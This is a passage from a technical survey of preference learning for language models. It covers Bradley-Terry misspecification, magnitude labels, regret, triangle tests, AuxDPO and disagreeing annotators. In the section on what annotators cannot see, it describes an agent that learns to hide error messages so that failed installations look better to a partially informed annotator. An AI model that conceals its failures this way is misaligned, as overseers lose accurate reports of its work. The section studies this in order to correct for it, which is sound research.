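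The rate of contradiction depends on how easily people can see a difference as well as on how much they care about it. We can therefore infer only κ times the difference in value from it, where κ is the choice sharpness used earlier. Suppose correcting the medical advice is worth 4 points, but the error is subtle and κ is 0.25. People then prefer the correction in σ(1) = 73% of comparisons. Correcting the spelling is worth 0.5 points, but anyone can see the mistake, so κ is 6 and people prefer the correction in σ(3) = 95% of comparisons. The fitted differences are 1 and 3, so the reward model values the spelling correction three times as much as the medical one, although its true value is one-eighth as large.

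Real datasets make this worse because, as Whitfill and Slocum point out, they usually contain only one label for each pair of responses. The reward model's estimate of the frequency therefore depends on other pairs that the network represents similarly, and those may have very different stakes.

### Trade-offs between prompts

This matters mainly because a policy can't always give the best response to every prompt. A network has finite capacity, and the KL penalty restricts how far the policy can move from the reference, so improving the response to one prompt may worsen the response to another. Without these limits, knowing which response is preferred in each pair would be enough to find the best one.

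Whitfill and Slocum prove that labels that record only the direction of a preference can't settle such trade-offs. Suppose only two models are feasible. The careful model gives correct medical advice but makes a spelling mistake on another prompt, while the tidy model spells correctly but gives dangerous medical advice. One developer values the medical correction at 100 and the spelling correction at 0.2, so the careful model is better for that developer. Another developer, who may be running a spelling tutor that nobody relies on for medical advice, values them at 0.1 and 0.2, so the tidy model is better. Both developers prefer correct advice to dangerous advice and correct spelling to a mistake, so their labels are identical, however many they supply. Any algorithm that sees only those labels must return the same model to both developers, and that model is the wrong one for one of them.

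To see whether trade-offs occur in practice, Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. This doesn't show that the network was incapable of improving on all 100 examples, because ordinary overfitting would produce the same pattern.

A good reply to the theorem is that its proof treats each label as an error-free report of the developer's preference, while labels under the Bradley-Terry model are noisy. The developer who values the medical correction at 100 would choose it every time, while the one who values it at 0.1 would choose it only 52.5% of the time. With infinite data, we could tell the two developers apart. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) find in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, as Skalse and colleagues do, that noise makes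 it possible to infer the relative sizes of rewards.

The reply is correct, but it depends entirely on the noise. The form of the noise must be known, and the data must contain some contradictory choices. At a difference of 100, the probability of a contradiction is about e^−100, so nobody could distinguish 100 from 50. The most demanding assumption is that κ is the same for every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum show that preferences between models determine the reward up to a separate constant for each prompt, which is harmless, and a single positive factor shared by all prompts. If κ varies, the fitted reward is scaled by a different factor for each prompt and can resolve trade-offs in the wrong direction, as it did with the spelling and the medical advice.

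### Asking how much better

Whitfill and Slocum propose instead asking annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. Money provides the same unit for every prompt. If each dollar is worth the same to the annotator, the amount equals the difference in reward, and with enough such answers, maximising the fitted reward yields the preferred feasible model.

They collected amounts from five annotators for more than 25,000 pairs of responses, taken from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness and from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare language models. The annotators stated amounts but didn't pay them. They reported that each item took about 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. One of them valued a proper answer about data structures at 6.34 when the alternative was the spreadsheet error "#NAME?", and a somewhat more formal definition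 of "nuclear family" at 0.13. (These amounts have been rescaled, since Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's answers by their standard deviation.)

They then trained one model on the amounts and another on binary labels with DPO. On unseen pairs, the model trained on amounts had 56% lower squared error in predicting the amounts. This is good evidence that the amounts contain a learnable signal, though the test favours the model trained on the quantity being predicted. They also argue that the amounts contradict the Bradley-Terry model because their distribution is more peaked than a logistic curve and has thinner tails. This argument is weaker, because Bradley-Terry puts logistic noise on each pair and doesn't constrain how the true differences are spread across pairs.

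The most direct experiment used two models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for annotators to judge each model as a whole. Annotators gave a binary label and an amount for each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. Training adjusted only one number, the weight of each model in a mixture of the two. Over 401 trials, training on amounts gave more weight to the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for DPO. In the 48 trials where the methods disagreed, training on amounts was right in 92% and DPO in 33%.

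In ordinary chatbot training on the collected data, the two methods ranked the preferred response higher about equally often, 51.6% of the time with amounts and 51.1% with DPO. When each pair was weighted by its stated amount, the method using amounts did better, at 56.7% against 52.8%. DPO did better on differences of style, at 66.7% against 55.6%. This pattern would be expected if amounts shift training effort toward important differences. Both models were weak, with win rates of 5.9% and 3.8% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares answers with GPT-4's. In a simulation where annotators reported exact score differences, using amounts gave a 50% higher average reward than DPO, but the simulation did not test whether people can report such differences accurately.

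### Summed reward or regret

When annotators compare stretches of behaviour, one must also assume which quantity they are judging. The usual assumption is that they add up the rewards within each stretch. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret instead, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. Write V\*(s) for the highest average return obtainable from state s. If every action has only one possible outcome, then

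regret = V\*(start) − (sum of rewards + V\*(end)).

Suppose a delivery van receives a reward of −1 for each step and starts five steps from its goal. In one clip it takes two steps toward the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. The rewards sum to −2 in both clips, so an annotator who judges by summed reward is indifferent. The regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for the first clip and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for the second, so an annotator who judges by regret prefers the first with probability σ(4) ≈ 98%.

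A developer who wrongly assumes that people choose by summed reward can still fit regret-based choices perfectly. In this setting, the negative regret of one step is R(s, a, s′) + V\*(s′) − V\*(s), which is the original reward after potential shaping with Φ = V\*. Like the split reward for "Definitely Canberra", this shaped reward works in the environment where annotators made their judgments but may mislead in another.

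If annotators choose by summed reward and all the clips have the same length, a constant added to the reward for every step also can't be detected from their choices, because it raises both sums equally. Adding 2 per step would give the van a reward of 1 for each step instead of −1, so its best policy would be never to arrive. Comparing complete journeys of different lengths would reveal the constant. Under the regret model, the same addition would change choices even between clips of equal length, because avoiding the goal would become optimal and annotators would prefer clips that avoid it.

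Knox and colleagues prove more generally that infinitely many comparisons of clips determine the set of optimal policies if annotators judge by regret. A clip has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal. Annotators choose such a clip over any other at least half the time, so their majority choices identify the zero-regret clips, which contain the optimal actions. The result holds for any link function that makes annotators more likely to choose the clip with lower regret, and even when their choices have no noise.

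The theorem is consistent with the results about gambles because its annotators judge by regret instead of by outcomes. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a risky one has an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. The risky action is better on average, by 0.5. If the prize were 9, it would be worse by 0.5. Annotators who judge outcomes without noise rank the win first, the safe outcome second and the loss last in both cases, so their labels don't reveal which action is better. Annotators who judge by regret prefer the risky action when the prize is 11, even if it loses, and the safe action when the prize is 9, even if the gamble wins. Their labels reveal the better action because they have worked out the average themselves, so the theorem needs annotators who already know the best way to act.

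Knox and colleagues studied how people judge by teaching participants the rules and payoffs of a grid-based delivery game and asking them to compare short clips. They kept 1,812 preferences from 50 people. With a scale fitted for each model, the average logistic loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for a coin toss. Regret fits better, but neither model fits well. These losses mean the regret model gave people's choices a typical probability of about 57%, and the summed-reward model about 54%.

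Developers might instead teach annotators to follow the model that the algorithm assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with a similar game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Displaying the summed reward or the regret next to each clip moved people's choices toward the displayed quantity, with about 40 people per group. Training people to calculate one of these quantities also moved their choices toward it, with 10 people per group. When trained participants moved to a new game, those who had learned to sum rewards kept doing so, but the choices of those who had learned to calculate regret were no closer to the regret model than the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired them out.

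Closer agreement with the assumed model also didn't guarantee a better reward. Training people to sum rewards made their choices fit that model more closely, but the reward learned from those choices led to good behaviour less often than the reward learned from the control group's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguities of summed reward.

Changing the question is easier, but its effects were small and hard to predict. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people significantly toward choosing by summed reward. Asking which path showed better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random outcomes, asking which path people would prefer to start with was meant to make them consider where the path left the vehicle, but it moved them significantly toward choosing by regret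 instead. These results show that wording can matter, but with only 9 or 10 people in each group, they can't establish which wording to use.

The choice between the two models makes no difference when annotators compare complete responses to a single prompt. Both responses start from the same state, so V\*(start) cancels, and nothing follows them, so V\*(end) is zero. The choice matters when annotators judge one turn of a longer conversation or part of an agent's work. For example, a clarifying question may have little value in itself and still be the best move, but only annotators who consider what comes next will rate it highly.

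### What annotators cannot see

An annotator who follows the assumed rule exactly can still mislead the algorithm if they don't see everything that happened. Lang and colleagues model this with an annotator who sees a log and assigns a probability to each sequence of events that could have produced it. The annotator values the log at its expected return under those probabilities and compares logs with the logistic link.

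In one example, an agent that can hide error messages has installed graphics drivers and can now try to install the CUDA package. Stopping gives a return of 1, and a successful installation gives 11. A failed installation gives −4 if the log shows the failure and −5 if the agent has hidden the error message. A log that doesn't mention CUDA could mean either that the agent stopped or that it hid a failure. If an annotator thinks these are equally likely, they value that log at (1 − 5)/2 = −2, which is better than the −4 for a visible failure.

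If the installation succeeds half the time, an honest attempt has an average return of (11 − 4)/2 = 3.5. An attempt that hides errors has an average return of (11 − 5)/2 = 3, but to the annotator it appears to be (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5. Standard training therefore teaches the agent to hide errors. No one could detect this from the comparisons, because they fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, with each log's apparent value as its score.

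Even a perfect correction for the annotator's beliefs doesn't determine the returns in this example. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors. If the annotator considers the two cases equally likely, the comparisons determine only the average of their returns, which is 11. The true returns are both 11, but returns of 1 for a success without error hiding and 21 for a success with it would produce the same labels. With returns of 1 and 21, an attempt without error hiding averages −1.5 and an attempt with it averages 8. When Lang and colleagues simulated this example, the corrected algorithm also learned to hide errors.

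Their theorem describes exactly what remains undetermined. Besides the usual constant, one can add to the return any change that averages to zero under the annotator's beliefs for every possible log, provided that changing the rewards of individual states can produce it. Sometimes no change meets both conditions. This happens in another example, where an agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, and the log shows nothing about NumPy whether the installation succeeds or the agent doesn't attempt it. Other logs, which leave no doubt about what happened, determine the value of installing Python and stopping. Subtracting its share from the value of the log that doesn't mention NumPy leaves the value of a successful installation that isn't logged, so there is no ambiguity.

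In three of four simulated cases, correcting for the annotator's beliefs led to the best policy where standard training failed, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck. They also prove that when no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. Estimating those beliefs even approximately is harder, because they differ from person to person and nobody in a complex environment has a probability for every possible sequence of events. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect about the few features that matter to them, but this would still require information that the comparisons don't contain.

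## Testing whether a single score fits the comparisons

In the Bradley-Terry model, the win probabilities for any two pairs among three responses determine the probability for the third. Having annotators compare all three pairs therefore shows whether a single score per response could have produced their choices.

### The triangle condition

Write f(y, y′) for the log-odds log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that y beats y′. Under Bradley-Terry, f(y, y′) = r(y) − r(y′), so for any three responses

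f(A, B) + f(B, C) + f(C, A) = 0,

because this sum adds each score once and subtracts it once. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, also prove the converse. Pick any response y₀ and give each response y the score f(y, y₀). The triangle formed by y, y′ and y₀ then makes f(y, y′) equal to the difference between the scores of y and y′. If the log-odds sum to zero around every triangle, a single score fits all the pairs exactly, and there is no need to check longer loops. This assumes that every pair has a win probability. If annotators compared only A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, there are no triangles, and one must check the sum around the square.

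Preferences can fail this test without being cyclic. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time and A beats C 75% of the time. The majority ranks A first, B second and C third. But the log-odds give 0.847 + 1.386 − 1.099 = 1.135 instead of 0. With the first two rates unchanged, A would have to beat C 90.3% of the time to satisfy the condition.

The test assumes the logistic link as well as a single score, so a failure may only mean that the link is wrong. If the data follow Thurstone's Gaussian link and both one-step win probabilities are 73.1%, as in the earlier comparison of the two links, the log-odds differ from the test's prediction by 0.10, and switching to the Gaussian link removes the discrepancy. No increasing link can fit the example above. If A scores higher than B, A's lead over C is larger than B's, so A should beat C more often than B does, but A beats C 75%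 of the time and B beats C 80% of the time.

### What the fitted scores converge to

A training algorithm will still return scores for A, B and C. Suppose annotators compare each pair equally often and each response has its own free score. Setting the derivative of the logistic loss to zero gives one equation per response, which says that its predicted win probabilities must have the same total as its observed ones:

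σ(a − b) + σ(a − c) = 0.70 + 0.75 = 1.45

σ(b − a) + σ(b − c) = 0.30 + 0.80 = 1.10

σ(c − a) + σ(c − b) = 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45

With C fixed at 0, the solution is 1.52 for A and 0.99 for B.

| Pair | True win probability | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 62.9% |
| B over C | 80% | 72.9% |
| A over C | 75% | 82.1% |

All three errors are 7.1 percentage points, as the equations require, because the errors in A's two pairs have to cancel. The order is right, but even unlimited labels would not bring these probabilities closer to the true ones.

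*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes the general case, starting from the dataset instead of a theory of how people choose. It defines the conditional preference distribution as the probability that y is the chosen response, given that a record for prompt x contains y and y′. If 70 of 100 records containing A and B have A as the chosen response, this probability is 70%. With ordinary annotation it is the win probability, but the definition also covers datasets in which nobody compared the responses, such as those that label a strong model's answers "chosen" and a weak model's "rejected".

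The main theorem about fitting follows from grouping the records by pair. If y is the chosen response in a share p of a pair's records and the model gives that choice probability q, the average loss on that pair is the entropy of p plus the KL divergence from p to q. The entropy doesn't depend on the scores, so minimising the total loss minimises the average KL divergence, weighted by how often each pair occurs in the data. If some set of scores makes every divergence zero, the weights don't matter. Otherwise, they determine how the errors are distributed across pairs.

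In the example, changing how often annotators compare each pair can even reverse the ranking. If they compare A with C and B with C more than eight times as often as they compare A with B, the first two pairs mostly determine the fit. Annotators prefer B to C more often than they prefer A to C, so B gets the higher score, even though they prefer A in 70% of direct comparisons with B. Two teams with the same annotators could therefore train models with opposite preferences between A and B if they sample pairs differently.

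Pukdee and colleagues checked the theorem on synthetic data with 16 items and true scores between −1 and 1. In one set of runs, the labels followed Bradley-Terry. In the other, the researchers shifted the win probabilities around three-item cycles, in the same pattern as the errors around the triangle in the table. This shift left the best-fitting scores unchanged, but those scores no longer reproduced the probabilities.

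| Comparisons | Score error, Bradley-Terry data | Score error, shifted data | Error in win probabilities, Bradley-Terry data | Error in win probabilities, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 8,192 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 4.3 points | 8.1 points |
| 131,072 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

The fitted scores approach their targets about equally fast in both cases, so someone who trained several reward models on increasingly large samples and saw them converge would have no reason to suspect a problem. The error in the win probabilities reveals the problem, but measuring that error requires the true probabilities, which are known only in a simulation.

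### Chosen and rejected responses drawn separately

Pukdee and colleagues show that one way of producing data guarantees a single score. If the chosen response comes from one distribution, p₊(y|x), and the rejected response comes independently from another, p₋(y|x), then Bradley-Terry holds with score log(p₊/p₋). Suppose the chosen response is A, B or C with probabilities 60%, 30% and 10%, and the rejected one with probabilities 20%, 30% and 50%. A is chosen over B in 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of the records and B over A in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%, so A beats B with odds of 3 to 1. By the same calculation, B beats C with odds of 5 to 1 and A beats C with odds of 15 to 1, which is the product of the other two odds, as Bradley-Terry requires.

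Conversely, if a single score fits the data, some independent pair of distributions would produce the same win probabilities, but the chosen and rejected responses in the actual data need not be independent. In ordinary annotation, they aren't. Suppose responses A, B, C and D have scores 3, 2, 1 and 0, every pair is shown equally often, and annotators follow Bradley-Terry exactly. Independence would require P(A over C) × P(B over D) to equal P(A over D) × P(B over C), but the products are 0.776 and 0.696. They differ because when the rejected response is good, the chosen one tends to be better still. Pukdee and colleagues suggest testing for conditional independence to diagnose misspecification, at least in simple settings, but with annotator-labelled pairs, such a test would reject data that a single score fits perfectly.

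Dependence is a more serious problem when one response is an edit of the other. Pukdee and colleagues mention chosen responses made by editing rejected ones, and corrupting a good answer to make a bad one creates the same structure. Suppose an editor inserts a wrong date into each good answer. The editing rule fixes every label in advance, so the good answer wins with a probability of 100%, which no finite difference in score can reproduce. Each good answer is also compared only with its own corrupted copy, so no comparisons link different good answers. A reward model can reach almost zero loss by detecting the inserted errors, without learning which of two uncorrupted answers people prefer. That may be enough for a narrow purpose, such as teaching a model to avoid wrong dates. But low loss on such data is not evidence that a single score fits people's preferences, though one may exist.

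### How much a single score costs

Wills and colleagues measure how far preferences depart from Bradley-Terry with the triangle-curl, I. They draw three responses independently from the distribution that supplies the compared pairs, add up the log-odds around the triangle, square the sum, and average over draws and prompts. I is zero exactly when Bradley-Terry holds.

In the example with A, B and C equally likely, three draws are all different with probability 2/9. If any two draws match, the sum is zero, because a response has log-odds of 0 against itself and the two remaining terms cancel. So I = (2/9) × 1.135² = 0.286.

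The triangle-curl limits how well any single score can do. Call the excess loss the amount by which the logistic loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows every win probability. Wills and colleagues prove that the smallest excess loss in a class of score functions is at most

(1/8) × (squared approximation error of the class) + I/24.

To get the second term, we score each response by its average log-odds against a random response. The differences between these scores are the closest possible to the true log-odds in squared error, and the residuals average to zero for every response. The score differences cancel around a triangle, so the curl is the sum of three residuals. These are uncorrelated, so the average squared residual is I/3. The logistic loss has a second derivative of at most 1/4, so an error of t in the log-odds adds at most t²/8 to the expected loss. Averaging over comparisons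 bounds the added loss by I/24. The first term measures how far the class is from these ideal score differences.

If all the true and predicted win probabilities lie between a and 1 − a, the excess loss is also at least a²I/6. The proof supports a larger lower bound, a(1 − a)I/6. For the example with a = 0.15, the excess loss is 0.0089. The stated lower bound is 0.0011, the larger one is 0.0061, and the upper bound is 0.0119.

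As long as the win probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, the lower bound implies that a positive triangle-curl leaves an excess loss that a larger network cannot remove. Wills and colleagues show that making a network wider and deeper can reduce the first term of the upper bound to almost zero. But a network of any size still outputs one number per response, and differences between such numbers always sum to zero around a triangle. A model that reads both responses together and outputs a preference directly would not have this limit, but it gives no score to maximise.

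The loss matters less in itself than what a policy does with it. For DPO, Wills and colleagues measure how often training increases the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, compared with the reference policy. They call this contextual preference accuracy. A calibration inequality, standard in the theory of classification, bounds the damage:

best possible accuracy − accuracy ≤ √(2 × excess loss).

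In the example, the right-hand side of the inequality is 0.133, so using a single score could lower accuracy by up to 13 percentage points. It doesn't actually lower accuracy at all, because the fit orders every pair correctly. The inequality gives a useful guarantee only when the excess loss is tiny. Wills and colleagues point out that even ordering every pair correctly doesn't establish that the trained model writes better answers, because both responses in a pair can become less probable while their ratio moves in the right direction.

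### When the policy can't express the reward

DPO has a second source of error that the triangle test cannot detect. Even if the annotators follow Bradley-Terry exactly, with a true reward r, the language model may be unable to represent the optimal policy for r.

*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) describes this geometrically. A reward function is a point in a space with one dimension for each combination of prompt and response. Each setting of the network's parameters gives an implicit reward β log(π/π_ref), and these rewards form a surface with no more dimensions than the network has parameters. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so the true reward usually lies off the surface. DPO then finds the point on the surface closest to the true reward in KL divergence, with each pair of responses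 weighted by its number of comparisons, as in the theorem of Pukdee and colleagues.

They construct an example with three responses and a single parameter θ. Relabelled to match the scores used earlier, A, B and C have true rewards 2, 1 and 0, and the policy gives them probabilities proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1. At θ = 0 it is the uniform reference policy. Moving θ in either direction raises one of A and B and lowers the other. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between B and C. B usually wins, so DPO raises B relative to C, and the only way to do that is to lower A. With β = 1:

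| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between B and C | 9.0% | 66.5% | 24.5% | 0.85 |
| DPO, all pairs compared equally often | 48.1% | 20.5% | 31.4% | 1.17 |
| Best policy of this form for the true reward | 66.4% | 9.1% | 24.5% | 1.42 |

Here, training on unlimited, perfectly consistent data made the policy worse than no training. Fitting a separate reward model first would avoid this if that model can represent the true reward, because reinforcement learning would then search for the best policy within the same restricted family. A more flexible policy would also help, which it would not do for a failed triangle.

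AuxDPO, the proposed correction, keeps the single training stage but adds an adjustable number to each response's implicit reward. Without limits, these numbers could fit all the labels by themselves, and the policy would learn nothing. Gopalan and colleagues therefore allow only adjustments that don't change which parameters are best for a policy close to the reference. In the example, the best θ near zero depends only on the difference between the rewards of A and B, so an adjustment can change A and B by the same amount and C by any amount. The true rewards (2, 1, 0) are then the sum of (0.5, −0.5, 0), which the policy can express, and an adjustment of (1.5, 1.5, 0). With all three pairs in the data, the fit is exact and the weights no longer matter.

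The argument holds only for large β, which keeps the policy near the reference. At β = 1, the method gives A a probability of 51%, whereas the best policy of this form gives it 66%. The practical algorithm also departs from the theory. It has two adjustments for every comparison and penalises violations of the restriction, which imposes one equation per network parameter. A language model has far more parameters than the dataset has responses, so plausibly only adjustments of zero satisfy all the equations. In that case, the strength of the penalty determines how much the method differs from DPO.

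AuxDPO nevertheless did better than DPO in tests on three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Gopalan and colleagues measured how often a trained model scored the better response above the worse one, using the reward-model benchmark RewardBench 2 and pairs made from MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. AuxDPO improved this rate more than DPO did in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and training data. When Llama 3.1 8B answered the MMLU-Pro questions itself after training on a general preference dataset, its accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. These gains are large, but they don't show that AuxDPO did better because it corrected for a limited policy class. Its extra free numbers for each response might also have helped by absorbing wrong labels, and none of these comparisons separates the two explanations.

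### Does only the order matter?

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that a reward model with wrong win probabilities can still choose the best of several candidates if it is order-consistent, meaning that it puts responses in the same order as the true reward. They assume that a true score exists and that annotators become more reliable as the gap between two scores grows, but they don't assume a specific formula relating reliability to the gap.

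Under that assumption, the defence works when all pairs are compared equally often and each response has a free score. If A is truly better than B, annotators prefer A to any third response at least as often as they prefer B to it, so A has the higher average win probability, or Borda score. In that case, the fitting equations above put the scores in the same order as these averages, so the Bradley-Terry fit ranks every response correctly, even with the wrong link.

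The argument fails when some pairs are compared more often than others. Suppose A, B, C and D have true scores of 2.5, 2, 1 and 0, and annotators pick the better response 70% of the time when the gap is 1 and 80% when it is 2.5. If they compare only A with D, B with C, and C with D, the fitted scores are 1.39 for A, 1.69 for B, 0.85 for C and 0 for D. This fit reproduces all three probabilities exactly but ranks B above A. The running example with 70%, 80% and 75% violates the assumption itself, because annotators are less reliable when comparing A with C than B with C. Even a correct order isn't enough for KL-penalised training.

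Sun and colleagues also prove that a model that agrees with nearly all the labels must rank most pairs correctly. If the model disagrees with a share m of the labels, their result guarantees at best that it orders a share 1 − 4√m of the pairs correctly, which is 11% when m is 5%. The guarantee exceeds the 50% expected from random guessing only when the model disagrees with fewer than 1.6% of the labels, but annotation error rates in their experiments ranged from 5% to 38%.

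Those experiments compared Bradley-Terry reward models with ordinary classifiers. The classifier looks at one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison, and its log-odds serve as the score. Across more than 12,000 runs with six base models and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, choosing the highest-scoring of 500 responses generally gave better results with the classifiers' scores than with Bradley-Terry scores. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. An existing reward model produced the labels by the logistic rule, so Bradley-Terry was the correct model of the noise. The results are evidence that the correct choice model isn't always the best one to fit to limited noisy data. The experiments didn't test what happens when annotators' preferences don't follow a single score.

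### Estimators that do not assume Bradley-Terry

The classifier of Sun and colleagues needs no choice model. With equally many winning and losing responses, its log-odds estimate log(p₊/p₋), the score that Pukdee and colleagues derive for independently drawn responses. When the draws aren't independent, this score is still well defined, but it describes how a response fared against the particular responses it was compared with. Pukdee and colleagues also consider modelling the full distribution of prompts, chosen responses and rejected responses, and computing win probabilities from that. This can represent cycles, but it requires modelling all the text.

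Another approach trains the policy to match p₊, the distribution of chosen responses, without modeling reward. An earlier method of this kind, direct density ratio optimization, estimates the ratio p₋/p₊, where p₋ is the distribution of rejected responses. That ratio grows without limit where chosen responses are rare, and training was unstable. In *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026) build on this method by estimating p₊/π_ref instead, assuming that the reference policy π_ref is a mixture of p₊ with weight α and p₋ with weight 1 − α. Under this assumption, the ratio can't exceed 1/α. The learned policy converges to p₊ as the data grow, if the network can represent it.

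When annotators compare two responses drawn from the reference policy, the assumption holds with α = 1/2, since every draw ends up as either a winner or a loser. The target p₊(y|x) is then the reference probability of y times twice its average win probability against a random reference response. With a uniform reference policy, the example that fails the triangle test has a target of 43% for A, 36% for B and 21% for C. The target is well defined even though the comparisons fail that test. But training can at most double the probability of any response, so even a response that always wins may remain rare. The consistency that Takahashi and colleagues prove is therefore convergence to the distribution of winning responses, not to the best response.

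### Testing a real dataset

Most preference datasets can't be tested for triangles directly. Sun and colleagues note that each response typically appears in one comparison, so N responses give about N/2 pairs and no triangles at all. Wills and colleagues leave the construction of an estimator for the triangle-curl to future work. A direct test therefore needs a separate collection of labels:

1. Sample prompts from the intended use and at least three responses to each, from the models that will supply training data.
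2. Have annotators judge every pair among the responses to a prompt, many times each, with different people and a random order of presentation.
3. For each prompt, compare the log-likelihood of the best-fitting scores with that of the observed win rates. If Bradley-Terry holds and labels are plentiful, twice the difference follows approximately a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom for three responses and (m − 1)(m − 2)/2 for m responses.
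4. Where the test fails, check whether the response with the larger lead also wins more often. If it does, another link may be enough.
5. Refit with the annotators kept apart, because pooling people who disagree can create the failure.

The test requires many repeated labels for each pair. With n labels per pair, the estimated sum around the example's triangle has a standard error of about 4.0/√n. Detecting its true value of 1.135 four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 100 labels per pair. Averaging over many triangles reduces the number needed for each, but noise biases the average of the squared estimates upward. At 10 labels per pair, noise alone adds about 1.6 to this average, more than the 1.29 that the real violation contributes. Splitting the labels into two independent halves and multiplying the two estimates of each sum removes this bias.

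With only one label per pair, even a complete triangle provides very little evidence about whether a single score fits. Under Bradley-Terry, labels can form a cycle by chance, and the two directions around the triangle are equally likely. In the example, a cycle forms in one direction 14% of the time and in the other 4.5%, but detecting this difference requires labeling the same triangle repeatedly. Different triangles have no common direction, so if each is labeled only once, only the total share of cycles can be measured. Bradley-Terry can produce any share up to 25%, which is what coin tosses would give, so the example's 18.5% doesn't show that it violates the model.

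Two indirect checks work on existing data because they pool pairs with similar features. One is to train a second model that reads both responses together, and compare its loss on held-out labels with that of the reward model. In the example, even a second model that predicted the win probabilities perfectly would lower the loss by only 0.013 per comparison, so confirming the gain would take about 1,200 held-out labels. The other check, based on the KL-projection theorem, is to refit the reward model with different weights on the pairs, for instance counting pairs from different models more heavily, and see whether its rankings change by more than sampling noise. If a single score is correct and the network can represent it, the weights shouldn't affect the rankings in a large sample. A change shows that the reward model is misspecified but doesn't identify the cause, since the weights would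 also affect the rankings if the reward network were too small.

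## What one reward model learns from annotators who disagree

When annotators have different reward functions and the developer pools their labels, it can happen that no single reward function fits the comparisons, even if each annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The pooled win probability is an average of several logistic curves, which is generally not a logistic curve itself.

### Two types of annotator

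Suppose 60% of annotators score A three points above B, and the other 40% score B six points above A. The larger group picks A in σ(3) = 95.3% of comparisons and the smaller group in σ(−6) = 0.2%, so A wins 0.6 × 95.3% + 0.4 × 0.2% = 57.3% of the pooled comparisons. With unlimited labels, the reward model puts A ahead by log(0.573/0.427) = 0.29. But the annotators' own scores put B ahead by an average of 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 3 = 0.6.

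Policy training magnifies the discrepancy. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability and β = 0.1, a policy trained on the fitted reward chooses A 95% of the time, whereas one trained on the average of the annotators' rewards would choose it 0.2% of the time.

The fit goes wrong because the logistic curve flattens at large differences. Annotators who prefer B by 6 already pick it 99.8% of the time, so a stronger preference would barely change their labels. If they preferred B by 60, A's fitted lead would still be 0.29, while the average difference would fall to −22.2. The curve is almost straight near zero, so pooling does little harm there. If we divide all the preferences in the example by ten, the fitted difference is −0.054 and the average is −0.06.

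Averaging also assumes that a point represents the same benefit in both groups. If the smaller group merely chooses more consistently, with a higher choice sharpness κ, its 6 points may represent no more benefit than the larger group's 3.

A single score can always fit one pair, so the misspecification shows only with a third response. Let both groups place C halfway between A and B:

| | 60% of annotators | 40% of annotators | Average |
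|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 1.8 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 2.4 |
| C | 1.5 | 3 | 2.1 |

A beats C in 51.0% of the pooled comparisons, and C beats B in 51.0%. Under Bradley-Terry, A would then beat B 51.9% of the time, but the actual rate is 57.3%, so these data fail the triangle test. If annotators see all pairs equally often, the fitted order is A, C, B, the reverse of the order by average utility.

A better algorithm can't solve this using the same data. A would also win 57.3% of comparisons if every annotator preferred it by 0.29, and in that population A is better on average. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that such pairs of populations exist for any nonlinear link function. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a similar result for what they call hidden context, meaning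 anything that influences the labels but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the instructions they followed or the day of the week. Any deterministic algorithm that uses only comparisons will get the order of average utilities wrong for some population, even with unlimited data.

Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. The high-income users would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but a minority of users need that information to judge whether they can afford college. A chatbot trained on the pooled labels learns to leave the information out.

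### The fitted order is the Borda order

If pairs are sampled suitably, the fitted reward ranks responses by Borda score, which is a response's average probability of winning against the responses it is compared with. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for unlimited labels, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each response any score. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof for any sampling distribution, provided that the two responses in a pair are drawn from it independently and the best-fitting scores are finite.

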